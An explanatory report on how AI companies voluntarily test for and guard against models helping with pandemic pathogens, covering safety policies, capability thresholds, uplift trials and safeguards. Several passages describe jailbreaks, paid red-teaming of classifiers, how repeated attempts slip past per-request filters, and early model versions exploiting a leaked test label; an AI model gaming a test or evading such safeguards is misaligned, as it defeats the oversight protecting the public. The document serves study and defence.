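# Voluntary self-regulation by AI companies against pandemic-relevant uplift

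## What AI companies have promised, and what the promise must prevent

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal of biology from their training text. Students, doctors and drug researchers put most of that knowledge to good use, but some of it could also help a person make or spread a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Since 2023, many of the leading developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model and release it or sell access to it, have promised to test their models for this kind of help and to keep it from people who should not have it. Governments asked for some of these promises, but they are all voluntary self-regulation, meaning rules that a company sets for itself or agrees with other companies, and that no law requires it to adopt or keep.

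### Uplift and its two forms

Pandemic-relevant uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of making or spreading a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, compared with using the internet and other ordinary sources. A model that repeats a textbook chapter on influenza gives no uplift, since anyone can open the textbook. Weeks of patient help can, however, make someone more likely to succeed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, likens such help to technical support that talks an ordinary person through a process that would otherwise go wrong.

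OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compares its models with a baseline of the tools available in 2021, the year before it launched ChatGPT. The baseline matters because, if developers used today's tools instead, each could argue that its model adds nothing to what a rival's model already provides. OpenAI states its baseline in its frontier safety policy, the published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collects the relevant passages from twelve such policies.

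Uplift figures also need a baseline. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Tripling someone's chance of success would be alarming if it started at one in a hundred, but would hardly make the world less safe if it started at one in a million. Amodei gave no baseline, so the estimate supports concern that risk is rising more than it supports any particular forecast of attacks.

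Uplift can do harm by giving more people the ability to cause a pandemic, or by letting people who already have that ability cause a worse one. Magic, a developer of coding models, is concerned about both. Its policy covers guidance that increases the "accessibility or severity" of biological weapons by enabling a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent or an expert to make a new one.

Amodei worries that wider access could bring together the motive and the skill for mass killing, which he thinks one person rarely has. A person able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a career and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who might want to do it lacks the training and discipline. A model could give the loner a virologist's skill, and Amodei suspects that there are many malicious but otherwise average people. He concedes it is a good objection that such people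 may never try, because a contagious agent could infect its maker, because it is hard to aim at anyone in particular, or because months of laboratory work require more patience than they have. He calls this flimsy protection, since motives can change and organised terrorists have shown plenty of patience. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. In The Irish Times' September 2026 report *Artificial intelligence*, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk AI poses in biology.

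The worry about severity concerns far fewer people, but they need much less help. When OpenAI prepared to launch ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, it planned for novices who want to make a known biological threat. Outside experts persuaded it to add a scenario in which skilled users create, modify and deploy known threats, according to *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report OpenAI published with the product. Skilled users' questions look much like any working virologist's, so this form of uplift is hard to block without hindering ordinary science.

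Most of the companies' promises cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Anthropic has deliberately focused on a narrower target, pandemics. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the journalist Billy Perrigo reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told him some biological weapons could kill people without starting a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every misuse of that sort. Kaplan singled out the worst cases because most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID killed millions. By his account, a single attacker who slips through could be enough, so the safeguards have to meet a standard that few consumer products face.

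### Closed weights, open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that a computer uses to produce each answer, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model. With closed weights, the numbers stay on the developer's servers and users only send requests and receive replies. The developer can therefore filter both, watch for suspicious accounts, ban them, and fix a fault for everyone at once. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer can neither see their requests nor recall the model.

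Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains the same access that an open release would give. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company guards its weights so heavily because anyone who obtained them could use the model without the protections that surround it. Companies have been much more willing to promise security against theft than limits on what they release. In 2023, seven of them agreed that weights should be released "only when intended", but Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how they would decide when to release them. Meta was then offering some of its most advanced models for download, while most of the other signers were not.

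### What makes a rule voluntary

A company's rule is voluntary if the company may drop it at any time, even if it has published the rule and followed it for years. Perrigo described Anthropic's policy and similar policies at other companies as ones that a company can change or abandon at will, with the company itself judging whether it has complied and damage to its reputation the only likely penalty for a breach. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts how Anthropic has already revised its policy.

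Ministers and presidents have announced several of the companies' commitments, but none of those announcements gave officials the power to punish a company for breaking them. Some of the rules are no longer purely voluntary, because California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

### From the White House to twelve published policies

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a list of commitments with the White House. The text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, commits them to "red-team" their models, or attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, and to give significant attention to ways a model could lower the barriers to making or using biological weapons. They also promised to bring in independent experts for this work and publish reports on the findings. That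 September the White House included the same biological clause in *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second round of signers.

The promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not bind a developer that merely matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The companies meant it to last until regulation covered the same ground, and the White House called it "only a first step" towards binding obligations in the preface that appears in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). The Associated Press noted the same day, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account. More basically, the companies had promised to look for biological danger but had said very little about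 what they would do if they found it. Ee and O'Brien found that the companies had not explained how the results of red-teaming would affect a decision to release a model.

Frontier safety policies were an attempt to fill that gap. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). These policies usually centre on a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must add those safeguards before release, and in the stricter policies must stop if it cannot.

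At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish policies of this kind. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the text, which contains the strongest sentence in the series. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer some way behind the leaders can sign without having any model that the promise covers.

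Four more companies have joined since Seoul. The British government added new names to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, which the signers had accepted as their deadline for publishing their safety policies. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of these companies were among the original sixteen signers. The other six original signers are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, which may have rules that METR did not count as a policy of this type.

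The twelve policies differ a lot in substance. All but Cohere's list biological weapons, or a category that includes them, among the dangers they cover. All twelve include some measures to prevent misuse of a released model, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

### 2025: the promise takes effect

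For almost two years these policies required little of the companies in biology, because the companies judged that their models could not yet give dangerous help. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. It did so because, as it later put it, it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the protections. OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent with stronger biological safeguards while saying that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

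Both companies accepted extra cost and some annoyance to users because of a doubt. This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary policy can change what a company does. But it comes from only two companies, both of which had helped invent this kind of policy, and each alone decided what its own test results meant.

The promise itself changed at the same time. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* observed that OpenAI was for the first time basing its argument for safety on its safeguards, not just on the model's lack of dangerous ability. A model that can't help an attacker stays harmless even if every filter fails. Once the model might be able to help, the public's safety depends on filters that the company has to run, pay for and repair for as long as anyone can use the model.

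### The claim, the reply, and four questions

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues against relying on voluntary self-regulation. He says that classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous answers, have generally held up well at Anthropic, even against sophisticated attacks. He credits some other companies with using them too, but not every company does, and nothing requires a company to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards whatever its rivals do, but all are worse off if they all do so. The harm from an outbreak would fall mostly on people who were never the company's customers, so it would not appear in the company's accounts. Amodei therefore considers self-regulation technically feasible but unreliable. His evidence that it is feasible comes largely from Anthropic, and it deserves checking like any company's claims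 about its own product.

The contrary view is that reputation and self-interest are enough. The signers of the 2023 commitments called robust red-teaming essential for "building successful products" and for public confidence. According to Perrigo, Anthropic has argued that its policy sets off a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build the best safety systems. The policy also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to finish its safeguards early, because the company cannot sell a model without them. Kaplan said that if Anthropic could restrain itself without losing money, other companies might follow.

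The events of 2025 fit this view reasonably well, but it has since lost some support among the companies themselves. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models, including for biological weapons, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He asked Congress for binding requirements, though he also wants the industry to build its own standards in the meantime. Companies can have commercial reasons to want their rivals regulated, so these statements do not settle whether the view is right.

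Whether anyone can rely on the promise comes down to four questions:

1. Can safeguards work, in the sense of stopping a determined person from getting dangerous help while biologists carry on with their research?
2. Will a company keep paying for them when they cost money and turn customers away?
3. Will every relevant company have them, including those that release open weights or never signed anything?
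4. Can outsiders tell whether a safeguard is in place and working?

Amodei's claim requires that safeguards work, and that either companies will stop paying for them or some companies will not use them. The case for self-regulation requires that safeguards work, that companies keep paying for them, that all companies use them, and that outsiders can check them. Outside checks matter because a company's reputation suffers only for failures that somebody can see, and the first visible failure of a pandemic safeguard may be an outbreak.

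## Deciding whether a model needs biological safeguards

Most frontier safety policies call for biological safeguards only once a model reaches a capability threshold, so a developer that underestimates a dangerous model's capabilities may release it without any safeguards, even if the developer has good filters available. Developers usually begin with automatically graded question sets, then have experts probe the model, and sometimes run trials with human participants. They compare the results with the threshold to decide whether the model needs safeguards.

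### Question sets

The best-known question set in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model OpenAI has broadly released, scored 55.8%.

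A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) made this point after examining eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Laboratory work involves a lot that no quiz can test. Models had also passed expert level on most public question sets, so a high score no longer distinguished one leading model from another. Ho and Berg found the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than its main rivals because it targets practical know-how that people rarely write down, but they were still wary of concluding from any quiz that an amateur could do more with a model's help.

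A model that refuses a question may well know the answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on know-how, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI used the adjusted score, which is the more cautious choice, but other developers do not have to do the same.

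### Expert red-teaming

Question sets help even less with new weapons, because nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist. For these, Anthropic relies on experts, who work through hard problems with the model and judge how much it contributes. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that the experts found its leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise missed.

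Outsiders cannot easily repeat these judgements. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on labour-intensive tests. Developers may also be tempted to run fewer of these tests because they take so much work. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October 2026, only automated biological tests, reasoning that it was well behind the company's best. That is probably reasonable, though Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

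### Trials with people

Neither method measures uplift directly, because neither compares people who have a model with people who don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift for work done at a computer. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did a single longer task under one of the two conditions.

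Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. The researchers describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. The chance of succeeding was between three and four times as high with the models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts.

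The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect this was because participants had to read the paper but not search for it, although a mistake in the instructions also made the result harder to interpret. If they are right, much of a model's help to a novice at this stage is in finding and understanding published work.

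The most useful trial so far took place in a laboratory, because making a virus takes more than answering questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks were a harmless stand-in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received coaching, and the models ran without their safety classifiers. One funder, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on the advisory board, but the researchers say that funders had no authority over the design.

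The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

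The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice has a 10% chance of completing a task with the internet alone, the central estimate raises that to about 14%, and the interval runs from about 7% to 26%. The low end would mean that AI makes the novice somewhat less likely to succeed, which is possible because the models in the trial often suggested the wrong materials.

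Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, so a modest gain is more likely than none. But the trial's estimate of 1.4 does not prove that the models of mid-2025 were either safe or dangerous. Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling, from the same period, is of something slightly different. A doubling falls inside the trial's interval and a tripling just outside it.

The participants' partial progress also suggests a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a task at which 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

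The trial may overstate or understate what an attacker would gain. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded were still far from being able to make a weapon. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image of their work. Models have also improved since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

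Trained biologists may gain more from a model because they can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. As part of its testing of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic ran a written trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model earned an average of 64% of the marks, against 37% for those with only the internet, though nobody produced a plan that the graders considered fully workable. No comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists appears to exist. This is a large gap in the evidence, because they are the people most likely to be able to use AI help to cause a worse pandemic.

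### How large is the risk?

Sceptics of biological risk from AI had a good case in 2024. That year, Peppin and colleagues concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that current language models posed no immediate biological risk. Some of them worked at Cohere, whose own policy leaves out biological weapons. They objected to assessments that lacked sound theory or rigorous methods, and wanted precise accounts of how a model would help an attacker and realistic experiments with proper controls.

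The first part of their conclusion was soon out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI's executives expected the company's upcoming models to reach its high-risk category for biology. The trial by Zhang and colleagues then made it hard to argue that models only repeat what a novice could find online, since the control group had internet access and did far worse than the participants who used models.

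The laboratory trial was much closer to the kind of experiment the sceptics had asked for, and it partly supports them. AI gave a large advantage in computer-based tasks but only a small and uncertain one in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the view that people learn laboratory skills by watching and doing. But over half of the group without AI grew cells to the required standard, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. At least some hands-on skills seem easier to learn alone than either side had assumed.

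The sceptics also argue that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Hong and colleagues could not test this because they provided the laboratory. Ho and Berg point out that many people already have access to one. This reply is stronger if the attacker is a trained biologist than if he is the untrained loner Amodei worries about.

Any numerical estimate of the overall danger is still guesswork. In a November 2025 report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind called its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

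### The thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two biological thresholds, which are much the same at both companies. The lower threshold concerns amateurs and known weapons, and the higher one concerns new weapons.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Latest decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **CB-1:** significant help for someone with a basic technical background to make known chemical or biological weapons | **CB-2:** ability to stand in for world-leading experts in developing new ones | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5: CB-1, not CB-2 |
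| OpenAI | **High:** meaningful help for novices to create known severe threats | **Critical:** help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or ability to carry out the full engineering cycle without human intervention | GPT-6 Astra: High, not Critical |

Google DeepMind is harder to compare with them. In biology, it starts by looking for scenarios in which a model could help an attacker enough to add harm "at a severe scale". Its main thresholds are critical capability levels. In April 2026, an update to its 2025 post on the framework added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, in certain fields. When a model reaches one, the company assesses the risk and takes proportionate measures before it becomes critical, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

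### Safeguards as a precaution

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have shown that its models cross even the lower threshold. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" CB-1. OpenAI ran four tests for High, and Astra exceeded the mark for concern on three. OpenAI described its decision as precautionary and said further laboratory trials might change it.

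Both companies apply safeguards anyway, as they first did in 2025, because a missing filter could contribute to a pandemic. Ho and Berg accepted this argument for Claude Opus 4. They thought the companies' tests gave no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but could not rule this out either, so the precaution was largely justified.

Uncertainty has had less effect on decisions at the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but acknowledged that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had treated uncertainty as it did at CB-1, it might have assumed that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

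The company instead restricted access to some biology research that could be used for good or harm. It has kept those wider restrictions for Opus 5.5 but does not apply them to Sonnet 5.5, which it considers much less able to help with new weapons. This is a sensible way to match protection to danger, but because both models are in CB-1, outsiders can no longer tell from a model's category which safeguards it has.

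In OpenAI's four current tests for Critical, a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, as a rough proxy for the ability to design something new. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four, coming closest with 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI set three of the cutoffs partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing them was difficult. Because the cutoffs are so provisional, the results are moderately reassuring at best.

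### When a company judges its own model

A company that decides whether its own model needs expensive safeguards has a reason to conclude that it does not. Ho and Berg noted that developers may have an incentive to test too little or to under-report their findings. This incentive can affect the decision even if the company falsifies nothing, because the company makes many choices in reaching it.

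A company can change the wording of its own threshold. Anthropic once described CB-2 as helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under its revised policy, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be what the company always meant. But the new wording appeared with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, a few weeks before the close call on Mythos 5. It would be much easier to argue that a model that gives significant help to well-resourced attackers had crossed the old threshold than the new one. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording for that reason, but it didn't need anyone's permission to do so.

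The company also chooses which score counts as worrying. OpenAI's threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test is 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. A model could therefore match a typical virologist and still fall below the threshold, even though an amateur attacker lacks a typical virologist's skill. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* made the same criticism of company tests in general, arguing that some thresholds were so high that real virologists would be classed as no cause for concern. Astra scores far above 31%, so the choice of threshold made no difference this time, but it could for a weaker model.

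Developers can also replace their tests, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI is retiring one of its tests for Critical partly because a label that the testers had left in the software let some early versions of Astra work out how many correct answers to look for. It may also retire two of the three High tests on which Astra exceeded the mark, because they may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Each replacement makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one.

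Most importantly, the company decides how much to publish. When Ho and Berg compared eight developers in June 2025, Anthropic had reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta had been less thorough, and xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they had run any. Outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another's tests, so when a developer reported no danger, they could not tell whether its model was safer or its tests were easier.

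Even Anthropic's relatively full account left Ho and Berg puzzled. In one trial, participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic said it would see significant additional risk if a model multiplied that score by five, which would require a score of 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic had not said so. Developers have good reason to keep dangerous details secret, but disclosing the maximum possible score is unlikely to be dangerous.

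Disclosure has improved in at least one case since then. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, includes an assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

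## The safeguards a developer can install, and how well they work

Once a developer decides that a model needs safeguards, it can change what the model knows, train it to decline dangerous requests, add filters, have investigators look for misuse, or restrict who may use the model. The evidence that these safeguards work is uneven. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters, but there is very little public evidence on how well any company catches suspicious accounts or protects its model weights.

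### Filtering the training data

A developer can search the training text for dangerous biology and remove it before training starts, so that the model doesn't learn it. But much of the same knowledge helps people make vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), an industry survey of biological safeguards, adds that a model may also develop dangerous abilities by combining harmless material.

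The strongest published test of data filtering comes from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their filter first checks each document against a list of terms common in papers on risky biology, and more than 90% of documents pass. A small language model can then read the rest and decide which to remove. The whole process takes less than 1% of the computation used for training. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the language model's review and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the total.

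The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one of two sets of questions about risky biology. The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted it for 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

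These were small models, though, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer about half the questions on a public test of risky biology. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little in that case, because a person who can find a document with a search tool could read it without the model. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because much of the models' help to novices seemed to be in finding and understanding published work. A filter on the training data would leave a good part of that help in place.

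Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest result. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge, measured on a four-choice test where guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, only 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering removed a third of that margin, lowering the score to 30.8%. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The researchers left the question of retraining to later work.

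Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict whether a filter will work well. Of the several classifiers they compared, the one that best sorted artificial documents did not help with real ones. When they added it as a second step, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained with no filter.

### Refusal training

Because filtering leaves some dangerous knowledge behind, developers also train the model to decline dangerous requests. They show it examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers. They then reward it for responses rated highly by human reviewers or, in some schemes, by another AI model applying written principles. According to the Frontier Model Forum, all its member companies include refusal training in their safety policies.

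Training a model to refuse stops a person who simply asks, but it does not remove the knowledge from the model. A jailbreak, an input crafted to get an answer the model was trained to refuse, can still extract it. Anyone who can retrain the model can also undo the refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the best public measurement of how well refusal training holds up under attack. An Anthropic model with refusal training and no other protection refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts that sought information on chemical weapons. The test was hard because people design jailbreaks to defeat refusal training, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles plain requests. But someone who wants to cause a pandemic will probably keep trying after a plain request fails.

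### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, including translations, paraphrases and imitation jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

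The first version, from early 2025, used two classifiers. One read the user's request, while the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off. Anthropic reported that the share of attacks that succeeded on the chemical-weapons test fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of real traffic.

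Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack the system. They were most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. Making a weapon involves many steps, and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong, so one lucky answer is much less useful than a reliable method. The researchers offered 405 people up to $15,000 to try to get answers to ten dangerous questions. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got the system to answer all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

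This impressive result came from an earlier prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the version with the 0.38% figure, so the study did not show that one system could achieve both.

Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), came closer and made two main changes. The new classifier reads the request and the answer together, because an answer's meaning can depend on the question. The system also runs a check that uses little compute on everything before it runs any check that uses more.

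The cheap check is a probe. While a model writes, it computes a great many intermediate numbers that it would normally discard. A probe multiplies each of these by a weight it has learned and adds up the results, which gives a running score for how dangerous the exchange looks. The score is smoothed over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. Since the model has already computed the numbers, the probe costs almost nothing. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

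final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a serious failure whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computation, relative to the old design | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
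| Old design: separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one second | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, and this low overhead matters for whether companies keep paying for classifiers. The gain for harmless users is less clear, because most of the drop in refusals seems to have come before the new design. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but the old design in this comparison refused only 0.073%.

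Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts on the new design. At the old design's failure rate, they would have expected three or four, but if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The new design is therefore probably stronger as well as cheaper, but the gain in strength is also uncertain.

Determined testers still get past the safeguards. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first version. Experts later found others with substantial effort for the design that runs a classifier needing little compute before one needing more.

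Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less accurate. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Such a model would be a poor guide for a novice who can't recognise a wrong answer. Cunningham and colleagues are less reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

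On the whole, these results support Amodei's claim that classifiers resist attacks well, at least for a closed model and an attacker without much expertise. One weakness of the evidence is that the published figures are Anthropic's own, although outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, attacked versions of the system. Another is that the questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so there is no separate figure for pandemics.

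### What a second layer adds

Developers use several safeguards at once because none is reliable alone. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that developers should always assume someone can get round any single safeguard, even if the model's weights are closed.

A second layer of safeguards could stop many of the dangerous requests that get past the first. Suppose that refusal training stops 90% of dangerous requests and a classifier stops 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 100 would get past the refusals and 5 of those would get past the classifier, so 0.5% would succeed.

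This works only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the classifier misses 5% of all dangerous requests, and the model also fails to refuse every one of those, 50 out of 1,000 get through, ten times as many. Some overlap is likely, because developers often build classifiers from language models similar to the model being protected, and an input that gets past one may get past the other.

The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends combining safeguards whose failures are unrelated. Anthropic's probe is a small example. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, even though the probe took much less compute to run.

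Even if only 0.5% of attempts get past a safeguard, a person who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. One answer is far from enough to produce a pathogen, but a developer that judges each request separately would not consider the 199 earlier attempts when judging the 200th.

### Monitoring and investigating accounts

A developer can monitor what an account does over time. The developer records which conversations its classifiers flag, searches for patterns such as repeated probing of the same forbidden subject, and passes the worst cases to human investigators, who can ban the user or alert the authorities. This can reveal a person whose individual questions all looked innocent.

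The main obstacle is that malicious users are extremely rare. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a service handles 10 million chats a day, that 10 of them are malicious, and that its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The classifier will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so even if it catches all 10 malicious chats, only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

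No team of investigators could examine 10,000 chats a day with much care, so the service needs a second stage. If a more accurate classifier cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept the real ones, investigators would have about 110 chats to read, 10 of them malicious. A team could manage that in a day, and people can judge what a classifier handles badly, such as whether the user is plausibly a vaccine researcher.

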